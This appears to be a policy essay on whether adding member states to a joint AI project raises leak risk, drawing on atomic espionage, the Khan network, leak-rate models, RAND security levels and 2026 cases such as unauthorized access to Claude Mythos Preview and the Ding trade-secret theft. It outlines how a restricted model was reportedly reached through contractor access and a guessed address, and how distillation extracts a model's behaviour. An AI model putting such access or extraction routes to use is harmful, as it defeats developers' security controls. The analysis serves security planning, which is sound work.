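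Fuchs warned the Soviets that plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, which would set off a slowly assembled bomb too early and waste most of its material. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so without his warning they might have discovered the problem only after their reactors were running. Fuchs also described the implosion bomb in detail. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told The Independent that his team had been developing its own design but chose to copy the American one because it "had already been tested".

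Khariton's choice reflected political pressure more than a lack of ability. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, an improved Soviet bomb tested in 1951 weighed half as much as the first and was twice as powerful.

### How much time the atomic spies saved

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months, though it did not claim that the Soviet Union would have failed without them. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. It noted, for example, that the United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, and that gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better than the other two. A country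 that knew this could skip the others.

But the American project had rich ore from the Congo and industry undamaged by war, so the same information might have saved it more time than it saved the Soviet Union. The committee also knew almost nothing about the Soviet program, and it included Pontecorvo without evidence that he had passed on anything before 1950. There seems to be no good reason to treat 18 months as a minimum.

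Later estimates of the time saved vary. Holloway believes stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, according to a summary of his book by the Carnegie Corporation (1995). According to Weapons and Warfare, Fuchs and Hall probably saved them one to two years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview* (2013), Wellerstein doubts that the spies saved very much time, because Beria trusted neither them nor his own scientists. Beria's officials rewrote stolen documents as the work of an unknown Soviet laboratory and asked scientists to comment on them. Beria also set two teams to work on the same problem without telling either about the other. Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British project, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that Khariton's team had to check everything because Fuchs's description might have been wrong.

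Russian participants have disagreed about who deserves the credit. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists produced the Soviet bomb. Khariton had a reputation to protect, but a senior official of the Russian foreign intelligence service, which had an interest in crediting the spies, largely agreed. According to the Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, he said that Soviet physicists did most of the work and that nobody could simply look at a bomb and copy it.

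American forecasts also reveal little about how much time espionage saved the Soviets, because the forecasters disagreed so widely about Soviet industry and uranium. Wellerstein writes that most scientists in 1945 expected a Soviet bomb in three to five years. It took four, which would suggest that espionage saved no time. But a CIA history quotes an official estimate from October 1946 that the Soviets would probably have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, which would imply a saving of up to four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Arthur Compton, a former head of the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

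### Why uranium and industry set the pace

A bomb is ready only when both its design and its plutonium are ready. Suppose that designing one would take three years with stolen plans and four without, while producing the plutonium takes four years in either case. The plans would save the designers a year but would not bring the first test forward. A leak would bring the test forward only if the design was the slower task, or if the stolen information also sped up plutonium production.

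Making plutonium was probably the slower task for the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviets did not know in August 1945 where to get enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the program, about half of them finding or mining ore. Some Soviet ore contained less than 1 percent uranium. An American company would not have thought such ore worth mining, but the Soviets could use forced labor.

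Kurchatov, the Soviet program's scientific director, first aimed to finish in 1947. The reactor for making plutonium started only in June 1948 and then had serious problems, and the first test took place in August 1949. The Soviets had been given a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, so the delay was not due to the lack of a design.

In 1945, Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide in Germany and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This uranium, obtained without espionage, may have helped the Soviet program about as much as all the documents from Los Alamos.

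Espionage probably still saved the Soviets some time, because the spies also reported on reactors and enrichment, and because scientists who did not have to invent a bomb could work on other problems. A saving of about a year seems plausible, but nobody can rule out a few months or two years.

A stolen design can also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets the latest American thinking on the hydrogen bomb, and one Soviet group worked from it. The idea was a dead end, but neither side knew that yet. Andrei Sakharov, who was in a second group that had not seen the intelligence, thought of a different design, which the Soviets successfully tested in 1953. The first group kept working on its approach until early 1954.

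### Centrifuge drawings and the skill to use them

The Soviet Union could get some tacit knowledge by bringing in the people who had it. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had made uranium metal for the German nuclear project, volunteered the whole team's services. Riehl later became the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labor for work on the Soviet bomb.

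Pakistan got much the same kind of help from A. Q. Khan, who brought home centrifuge designs and more than three years' experience in a Dutch centrifuge laboratory. Pakistani engineers could see from the designs which dimensions and materials had already worked, so they could skip much of the trial and error that had occupied European laboratories since the 1960s. Khan's list of suppliers may have been just as valuable, because it let Pakistan buy finished parts, such as precision tubes and vacuum pumps, that it lacked the skill to make.

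Pakistan still needed years of engineering after Khan returned in December 1975. By Khan's own account, it first enriched uranium in 1978, but it seems to have reached weapons-grade material only in the early 1980s. Albright and Hinderstein explain part of the difficulty in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. A centrifuge has about 100 different components, so a plant with 10,000 machines needs about a million parts, many of them hard to make. Workers also have to assemble each machine precisely enough that it doesn't shake itself apart, and keep thousands of machines running together.

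Khan's later customers had similar trouble. His network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for many parts of the P-2, Pakistan's more advanced centrifuge, but a South African engineering company working for the network still failed to make the steel rotors. Libya ordered a complete plant with technical support, but Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya would still have needed four or five years to put it together. Iran first received help from Khan in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Export controls and Iran's own priorities probably explain some of that delay.

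The drawings were still important. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuges at all without Khan's network. Designs that Khan took in the 1970s were still worth selling to Libya nearly 30 years later, so the total harm went far beyond the years the designs saved Pakistan. Maclean's uranium figures, in contrast, were of little use after a few years.

Iran also received 500 used P-1 centrifuges. Together they could have made only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb each year, so Iran would still have needed about 1,500 more centrifuges to make a bomb a year.

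### What stolen model weights are worth

A thief who steals a model's weights can copy the file onto as many computers as he has. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model takes much less skill than making it, but the chips needed to run it may be expensive.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this expense could make stolen weights less valuable. Companies can improve a model's answers by training it with more computation or by scaling inference, which means letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Ord considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level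 model, which was falling by about a factor of four each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale on which companies run leading models.

Ord's own rough figures provide a test of this. He assumes a model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text. Leaving out constants and later stages of training, he calculates training compute as parameters times training tokens, which gives 10^25. The compute for running the model is parameters times tokens per answer times the number of answers. A typical answer had about 1,000 tokens, so a hundredfold increase makes it 100,000.

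| Answers the thief wants | Computation to run the model | Share of total computation that theft saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^21 | 99.99% |
| 100 million | 10^25 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 10^27 | 1% |

Ord's argument therefore applies well to a thief who wants to run a national chatbot, but poorly to one who wants help with a few thousand hard problems, such as finding flaws in a rival's military software. A state could do a great deal of harm with those few thousand answers.

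Ord's argument also depends on training computation leveling off, which did not happen. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, probably took more than 20 times as much training computation as GPT-4. xAI reported spending about as much of it on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as on the initial training. Ord himself discusses the possibility that companies would use long computations to produce better training material, so that the next model could give good answers more quickly. Stealing that model's weights would then save a thief more, because they would contain the results of those long computations.

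Another objection is that the cost of training a model measures the value of stealing it only if the thief could have trained it. A state that lacks the methods or enough chips could not have done so, and the theft gives it a capability it would otherwise lack.

A state with few chips can still run only a limited number of copies of a stolen model. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. Suppose the number is one million. A thief with 1 percent as many chips could run 10,000 copies, or only 100 if each copy needed a hundred times as much computation. A hundred copies might be enough for some espionage or weapons work, but not to transform an economy or compete with the original owner in AI research.

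Weights also lose value over time. If the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of four each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $250 million to match after one year and about $63 million after two. A thief who could legally download a model almost as good would gain even less. The stolen weights also do not improve, so to keep up, the thief has to steal again or learn to train models himself.

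### What research secrets are worth

A research secret can help the receiving state with every model it trains afterward. If a method cuts the computation needed for training by two-thirds, a state that learns it can train three models with the computation it once needed for one, or use that computation to train a stronger model. It keeps this advantage year after year until its competitors discover the method too.

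A method for training AI can be short enough to explain in one conversation. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, repeatedly used a long search to find better moves than its neural network proposed on its own, then trained the network to predict those moves. According to Ord, it took 36 hours to surpass an earlier version that had trained for months. DeepMind published the method, but if the company had kept it secret, an employee could have leaked the main idea from memory.

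Even a hint that an approach works can be valuable. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed that performance rose with more reinforcement learning and longer inference, but did not publish the full method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but the announcement at least confirmed that it was worth pursuing, much as the bombing of Hiroshima confirmed that atomic bombs were worth pursuing.

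The same example suggests research secrets may not last long. Physicists in several countries worked on fission at the same time and reached similar conclusions, and AI researchers often do too. A secret that competitors would discover on their own in six months gives at most six months' advantage. Knowledge of what failed may stay useful longer, because companies have less reason to publish it and others may keep repeating the mistake.

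Tacit knowledge matters here too. Ord notes that many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference, and that getting past this point takes substantial research. A written summary might not explain how to get past it, or how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. A state that recruits an experienced researcher will probably learn more than one that steals their notes, just as Iraq benefited from having German centrifuge specialists there in person.

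A lack of chips limits an AI program in roughly the way that a lack of uranium limited the Soviet bomb program, but research secrets can partly make up for a lack of chips. Fuchs's drawing of the bomb did not give the Soviets any more uranium, whereas a more efficient training method lets a state do more with the chips it has. A state with few chips might therefore gain more from such a method than from a stolen model that it barely had enough chips to run. A state with many chips could use the stolen model at once, and the method would help it build the next one.

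## Whether each added member state adds risk

The case against large partnerships is that the chance of a leak rises with every state that joins. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each new member brings people with access whom the program would not otherwise have had.
2. Each person with access has some chance of leaking.
3. Nothing else about the new membership lowers the risk by as much.
4. So the risk rises with each new member.

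The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Few people would deny that a person with access might leak. It is much less clear that a new member state always adds people with access, or that nothing offsets the risk they bring. The argument also doesn't establish the size of the increase, which has to be calculated separately.

### The formula

If a person's leak rate is p, the chance that he keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, builds up from there. Two people both keep it with probability (1 − p)², three with probability (1 − p)³, and so on, provided that they act independently. Extra years work like extra people, so n people keep a secret for t years with probability (1 − p)^(n·t). For a joint program, one multiplies the members' probabilities together and subtracts the result from 1:

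chance of at least one leak = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)^(n_i·t)

Here n_i is the number of people from member i with access, p_i is their leak rate, t is the number of years, and ∏ means multiplying across all members, including the host.

The numbers in this example are invented. Host staff have a leak rate of 0.01% a year and partner staff 0.03%.

| Program | Host staff | Partner staff | Chance of a leak in five years |
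|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 1,000 | 0 | 39% |
| Many partner staff added | 1,000 | 400 | 67% |
| Partner staff replace host staff | 600 | 400 | 59% |
| Few partner staff added | 1,000 | 40 | 43% |

The number of member states affects the risk only by changing how many people have access and how likely they are to leak. The chance of a leak is 67% whether one state sends all 400 people or ten states send 40 each. A new member that sends only four people raises the host's 39% chance by less than half a percentage point. If partner staff were as reliable as the host's, adding 400 of them would raise the chance to 50%, and replacing 400 host staff with them would leave it at 39%.

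The number of member states can therefore be a misleading measure of risk. NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps has a headquarters in England with more than 400 permanent staff from over 20 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *UK* (2026). One country could presumably staff it with about as many people. The other members add more risk in their own capitals than at the headquarters, because more officials there may read its papers.

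In a very large program, some leak is almost certain even without partner staff. With 10,000 host staff, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 99.3%, and adding 400 partner staff would raise it only to 99.6%. The expected number of leaks is a better measure for a program of that size, and it would rise from 5 to 5.6.

### Grimes's estimates of leak rates

The best-known attempt to put real numbers into such a formula is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which estimates how long a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. Grimes assumed that people leak independently and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. He estimated leak rates from three exposed secrets by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

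| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an American internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure at Grimes's lowest leak rate, but only about 40 could at his highest. The invented program with 1,000 host staff would have a 2% chance of leaking in five years at the lowest rate and a 71% chance at the highest. That range is much wider than the difference the 400 partner staff made, so nobody can say much about the effect of a new member without a better estimate of the leak rate.

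Critics soon found mistakes in Grimes's mathematics. He should have used the expected number of leaks in a year, but he used the chance of at least one, which can never exceed 1. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article by Dutch skeptics, points out that this error hardly matters for small groups but understates the risk for very large ones. For example, Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cure for cancer would have a 95% chance of exposure after 3.2 years. With the expected number of leaks, the chance reaches 95% after about one year.

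*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. That is impossible, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, which left Grimes's conclusions about groups of constant size unchanged.

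Employees who leave a secret program still know what they learned. If the invented program replaced 200 of its 1,000 staff each year, about 2,000 people would know its secrets after five years. The chance of a leak over those five years would be 53% instead of 39% if former staff leaked at the same rate as current staff.

Grimes's data are a bigger weakness than his mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which would make his leak rates too high, and counted everyone in the institutions involved instead of just the people who could have known, which would make the rates too low. Robbins thinks that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. If 300 did, the leak rate would be 100 times Grimes's figure. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the true rates were probably higher than his estimates,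 but with only three cases it is hard to be sure.

Grimes's rates also describe a different kind of leak. All three secrets were scandals, exposed by people who wanted the public to know. A spy tells one government and hopes nobody else finds out, and he may see nothing wrong with the program he betrays. The one known spy among American scientists at Los Alamos implies a leak rate of about 0.13% a year, five times Grimes's highest estimate. Grimes's model is useful mainly for showing how risk grows with the number of people and the length of time, and much less for estimating the leak rate.

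### Replacement and unequal access

A new member state can still add risk even if its staff replace host staff instead of adding to them. In the invented example, a partner employee is three times as likely to leak as a host employee, so each one would have to replace three host employees to leave the risk unchanged. A few foreign specialists might do that if they made a large team unnecessary, but ordinary staff would not.

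A partner can also save time. Suppose that 40 partner staff join the 1,000 host staff and the program finishes in four years instead of five. The chance of a leak before it finishes is 36%, compared with 39% for the host alone. Finishing sooner helps only with secrets that lose most of their value once the work is done, such as the program's existence, because others, such as a weapon design, still need protection afterward.

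Another objection is that membership need not bring much access. If a partner contributes 400 people but only 40 see anything secret, the chance of a leak is 43% rather than 67%. Grimes thought that conspiracies probably stay secret because they involve few people, not because their members are unusually discreet. A joint program can limit access this way by giving some members money, influence or finished products instead of secrets. It might also divide a secret, for instance by giving each member only part of a model's weights.

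Members can have unequal access even in a close union. In March 2026 the European Union decided to withhold confidential data from Hungary because of a serious threat to European security, according to the Ukrainian news report *Євросоюз обмежує доступ Угорщини до секретних даних* (Литвин 2026). Euronews' *Hungary expels 10 Russian diplomats for 'unacceptable activities'* (2026) reports that Hungary expelled ten Russian diplomats that September. One expulsion is weak evidence that a country has become a safer partner, but a member's leak rate can rise or fall after it joins, so a program should be able to change that member's access without removing it from the program.

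Limits on access sometimes fail. Khan saw papers above his clearance, and even a member state with very few people in a program will want one of them on the liaison staff.

### Leaks that come in clusters

The formula is valid only if one person's decision to leak has no effect on anyone else's, but spies often worked in groups, such as Julius Rosenberg's network.

A member's staff can also share a weakness, such as a vetting office run by a spy. Herman Simm ran Estonia's, and he spied for 12 years, according to Lobjakas's *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (2009). Fox News' *Russian Spy in NATO May Have Passed U.S. Missile Shield Secrets* reports that his job gave him access to every top-secret document from the other allies. That is probably an exaggeration, since NATO had no reason to send Estonia everything. But NATO ranked him among the most damaging spies in its history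 in a classified assessment, according to Atlantic Council's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy “Most Damaging in Alliance History”* (2010).

In another invented example, the partner's leaks are clustered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival controls the partner's vetting office. If it does, each of the 400 partner staff has a 0.3% chance of leaking each year, and otherwise they never leak. Their average rate is still 0.03% a year, but the chance of at least one leak from the whole program falls from 67% to 45%, because the partner's leaks mostly happen together. If the rival controls the office, it can expect six leaks from the partner's staff over five years.

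Clustering therefore helps a program if a single leak would reveal its whole secret, such as a file of model weights, but it hurts a program with many separate secrets, because a rival could collect most of them at once.

In the extreme case, a member government orders its own people to spy. Their loyalty then makes them more likely to leak, and vetting by that government offers no protection. This can happen among close partners. Euronews' *Commissioner Várhelyi faces criticism after spy ring confirmation* (2026) reports that a leaked EU document confirmed that a Hungarian spy ring existed.

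### When an outsider becomes a member

A state outside a program may try to steal its secrets. If it joins, it gets at least some of them lawfully and has less reason to spy. It also gains a reason to keep them from others, because they are now its secrets too. If France had been a member of the wartime atomic partnership, Guéron's conversation with de Gaulle would have been an ordinary briefing.

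Admitting a state could lower the total risk of a leak if the state then stops spying on the program. Suppose the host has 1,000 staff, each with a 0.01% chance of leaking the secret each year, and an excluded state has a 5% chance each year of obtaining it by spying. The chance of a leak over five years is then 53%. If the state joins, stops spying and sends 40 people, each with a 0.03% chance of leaking each year, the chance falls to 43%.

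But this calculation gives a leak to an ally like France the same weight as a leak to Moscow. Admitting an ally replaces the risk that it will spy with the risk that its people will spy for someone else. The ally's officials also become more attractive targets. The columnist Laas Leivat argues that Russia valued Estonia as a target because its security services had a good reputation, not because they were incompetent.

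The argument from motives is strongest for a capable state that would otherwise spy hard or build the technology itself. It is weak for a small friendly state that would have tried neither. Some states would also keep spying after they joined, to get whatever the other members still withheld.

### A spy service can pick the weakest member

The best reply to these objections is that leak rates depend partly on the efforts of a rival spy service, which can focus on wherever success is easiest.

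Suppose the service can make ten approaches a year. If each approach to the host's staff has a 1% chance of success, the service has a 39% chance of recruiting at least one spy over five years. Then a partner joins whose staff can be recruited with a 5% chance per approach. If the service makes all its approaches there, its five-year chance rises to 92%. It hardly matters whether the partner has 40 people with access or 400, as long as there are enough to approach. Replacing host staff with partner staff doesn't help either, and the host's careful vetting no longer protects the secret.

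Hirshleifer (1983) gives the general form of this problem in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, an economics paper on goods that everyone in a group shares. Under what he calls the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least generous member provides. The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own shore. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is.

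Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines a system in which each member chooses its own level of effort. No member gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so they all settle at that level. If being careful is harder for some members than for others, the system becomes less reliable as more join, because a larger group is more likely to include a member that finds it very hard. If the members are identical, adding more doesn't change reliability.

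An example illustrates the first of these results. Let effort x protect the secret with probability 1 − e^(−x), and let each member value this protection at 1 and have a cost c per unit of effort. A member adds effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost, which happens when e^(−x) = c. The secret then survives with probability 1 − c, where c is the cost of the member with the highest cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the highest averages 0.33 among two members, 0.42 among five and 0.45 among ten. The average chance of keeping the secret is therefore 67%, 58% and 55%, so adding the sixth to tenth members lowers it less than adding the third to fifth.

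This supports the narrower claim that a new member adds risk if it is easier to penetrate than every existing member, and otherwise adds little or none. Admitting Canada to a partnership that already relied on British vetting might have made no difference to a Soviet recruiter.

Even this claim needs qualifying, because a spy service may not know which member is weakest, or may have nobody suitable to approach there. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses a milder "weaker-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count, and this seems closer to espionage. Careful members are also unlikely to relax as much as Varian's model predicts. The United States, for example, vets its staff to protect many secrets it does not share.

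A spy service also cannot choose who volunteers, so the original formula describes volunteers such as Hall, Khan and Delisle better than the weakest-link model does. The weakest-link model is a better fit for Simm and Maclean, whom the Soviet or Russian services recruited. In November 2026 British police arrested an American officer at the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps on suspicion of spying for Russia. Miller and Cook (2026), in *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified*, report that officials did not believe any information had reached Russia, which denied any link to him. The case is only an allegation, but the suspect did not come from a small or new member state.

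Varian's remedy for weak links is a standard of due care, under which a party that falls short must pay for the others' losses if the system fails. No court could make a government pay for a lost bomb design, but partners can suspend a member, as the Americans did with Australia in 1948. The threat of suspension works only if the partners can see who is falling short. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that people shirked least under the weakest-link rule, but they contributed in turn, so later players could see what earlier ones had given. Governments can rarely observe how carefully a partner vets its staff.

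A rival may also learn from a common clearance standard what its agents should hide. According to Leivat, NATO members agreed that past Communist Party membership would not automatically bar someone from a clearance, but attending one of the party's elite schools would. Russian handlers then advised their agents to conceal such schooling.

### Detection across borders

A spy in a joint program can also avoid detection by operating across members' borders. According to the Warsaw Institute, Simm met his Russian handlers several times a year in various EU countries, and Russian diplomats in Estonia took no part, so Estonian officers watching the Russian embassy would have seen nothing. When a spy works in one country, holds a clearance from another and meets his contact in a third, each security service may see only innocent activity. If partner spies go undetected for four years and host spies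 for two, each partner spy has twice as long to pass on secrets, even if the two groups have the same leak rate.

However, extra members can help detect spies. Preventing leaks is a weakest-link problem, but finding a spy is closer to what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot problem. The greatest single effort decides the result, so one good service can be enough. American codebreakers found the evidence against Fuchs and Maclean that British vetting had missed. One of Simm's handlers led Western services to him, and Estonia's security police built the case with allied help. But under this arrangement, the other members are tempted to leave detection to the most capable one.

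Cooperation between services can also break down after they find a suspect. British police, the FBI and the American military jointly investigated the officer arrested in November. Nieberg (2026), in *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, reports that six days after the arrest it was still unclear which country would charge him, because Washington had asked for custody. By then he could do no more harm. Delay is more dangerous while a suspect still has access, as when the Dutch moved Khan to other work without telling Britain or West Germany why. Even a new member with an excellent security service can do little about a spy if its partners are too embarrassed to tell it about him.

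## How AI model weights and research secrets leak today

How much risk new members would add to a joint AI project depends partly on how likely the project would be to leak without them. The best guide to that is how well AI companies protect their secrets now, since a joint project would probably rely on the companies' staff, software and data centers.

### RAND's five security levels

The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights, each of which should usually stop a certain class of attacker. Another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), applied the same scale to research secrets.

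| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Most they would spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million (an employee has less money but already has access) |
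| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

A disgruntled employee acting alone is a level 3 threat, while an agent like Maclean, recruited and supported by a foreign service, is level 4 or 5. The most capable states can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. The $10 million budget for one is small compared with the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

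Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a company has reached, because companies have good reasons to keep their defenses private. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most leading developers might already be taking the measures the lower levels require. They thought companies could probably start on level 3 right away, which suggests that many had not finished it. Level 2 therefore seems a reasonable guess for research secrets at a typical leading developer, though some companies may protect their weights better.

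Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. They concluded that AI companies and governments had yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that the leading companies face state threats that no single company can handle. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, which gives them an interest in finding security poor. But the RAND studies, from a nonprofit, also conclude that companies might need government help to reach the highest levels of security.

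### Weights that have already leaked

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts, found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had happened. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-funded states.

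Weights have leaked without a break-in, however. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 the American company Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. A year later the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither company had guarded these weights very closely. But the Mistral leak came from outside the company's staff, and the LLaMA leak probably did too, since many outside researchers had copies.

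### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

The best-known AI security breach of 2026 also involved an outside firm, though nobody is known to have taken any weights. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. It gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight large companies and about 40 other organizations.

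On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the forum existed to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined his access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed the model's online address.

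Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. There is less evidence for the source's claims that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models and had avoided carrying out cyberattacks.

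The group could send requests to Mythos and read its answers, but no one has reported that it obtained the model's weights, which stayed on computers the group did not control. A company can end this kind of access once it finds out, but it cannot take back copied weights. Even so, a spy could learn a great deal from a model before losing access, and the group was reportedly still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story.

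David Lindner, the head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. This is essentially the argument against adding member states, but the incident supports it only in part. The man whose access the group used worked for a contractor, as Khan had. His firm tested models for Anthropic, which might well have hired such a firm even if it had given the preview to nobody else, so choosing ten companies instead of 40 might have made no difference.

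The leak also happened sooner than the rates in Grimes's model of conspiracies would suggest. If 2,000 people had access, Grimes's highest rate, 0.0245% per person per year, would put the chance of a leak on any given day at about 1 in 750, yet this one happened on the first day. One incident cannot establish a rate, and the forum's members were looking for a way in. But people may share access to a model much more readily than they would betray a secret, because letting friends try a new product feels much less serious.

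Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China had already done so. That is speculation, though RAND's experts would agree that a major state has far better means of getting in than a forum does.

### Research secrets and the Linwei Ding case

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. A company may notice someone copying a huge file of weights, but it is much less likely to notice a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, who worried most about leaks through people, including deliberate spies and employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some risks, such as former employees and exposed passwords.

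The main defense is to divide the work so that few people know all of it, much as Groves tried to do. Companies' own AI tools could undermine this, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show an engineer the methods of a team he is not supposed to know about. At levels 4 and 5, a company would also need isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow research much more than guarding a single file would.

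The theft of AI secrets by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, is well documented because the case went to trial. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training models.

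In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was running his own Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began.

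A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", with no sign that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

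On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

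Ding therefore counts as a leaker but not as a proven spy. Google had hired him directly, so he was equivalent to host staff. He was easier to convict than many leakers would be, because he left a record of uploaded files. A researcher who memorized a training method and took a job abroad might leave no such evidence, and a court might struggle to distinguish the secret from his general skill.

### Distillation

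In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can lose secrets when a competitor does it without permission. The new model has different weights and imitates only the original's behavior, often imperfectly, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes distillation as partly reconstructing the original's weights.

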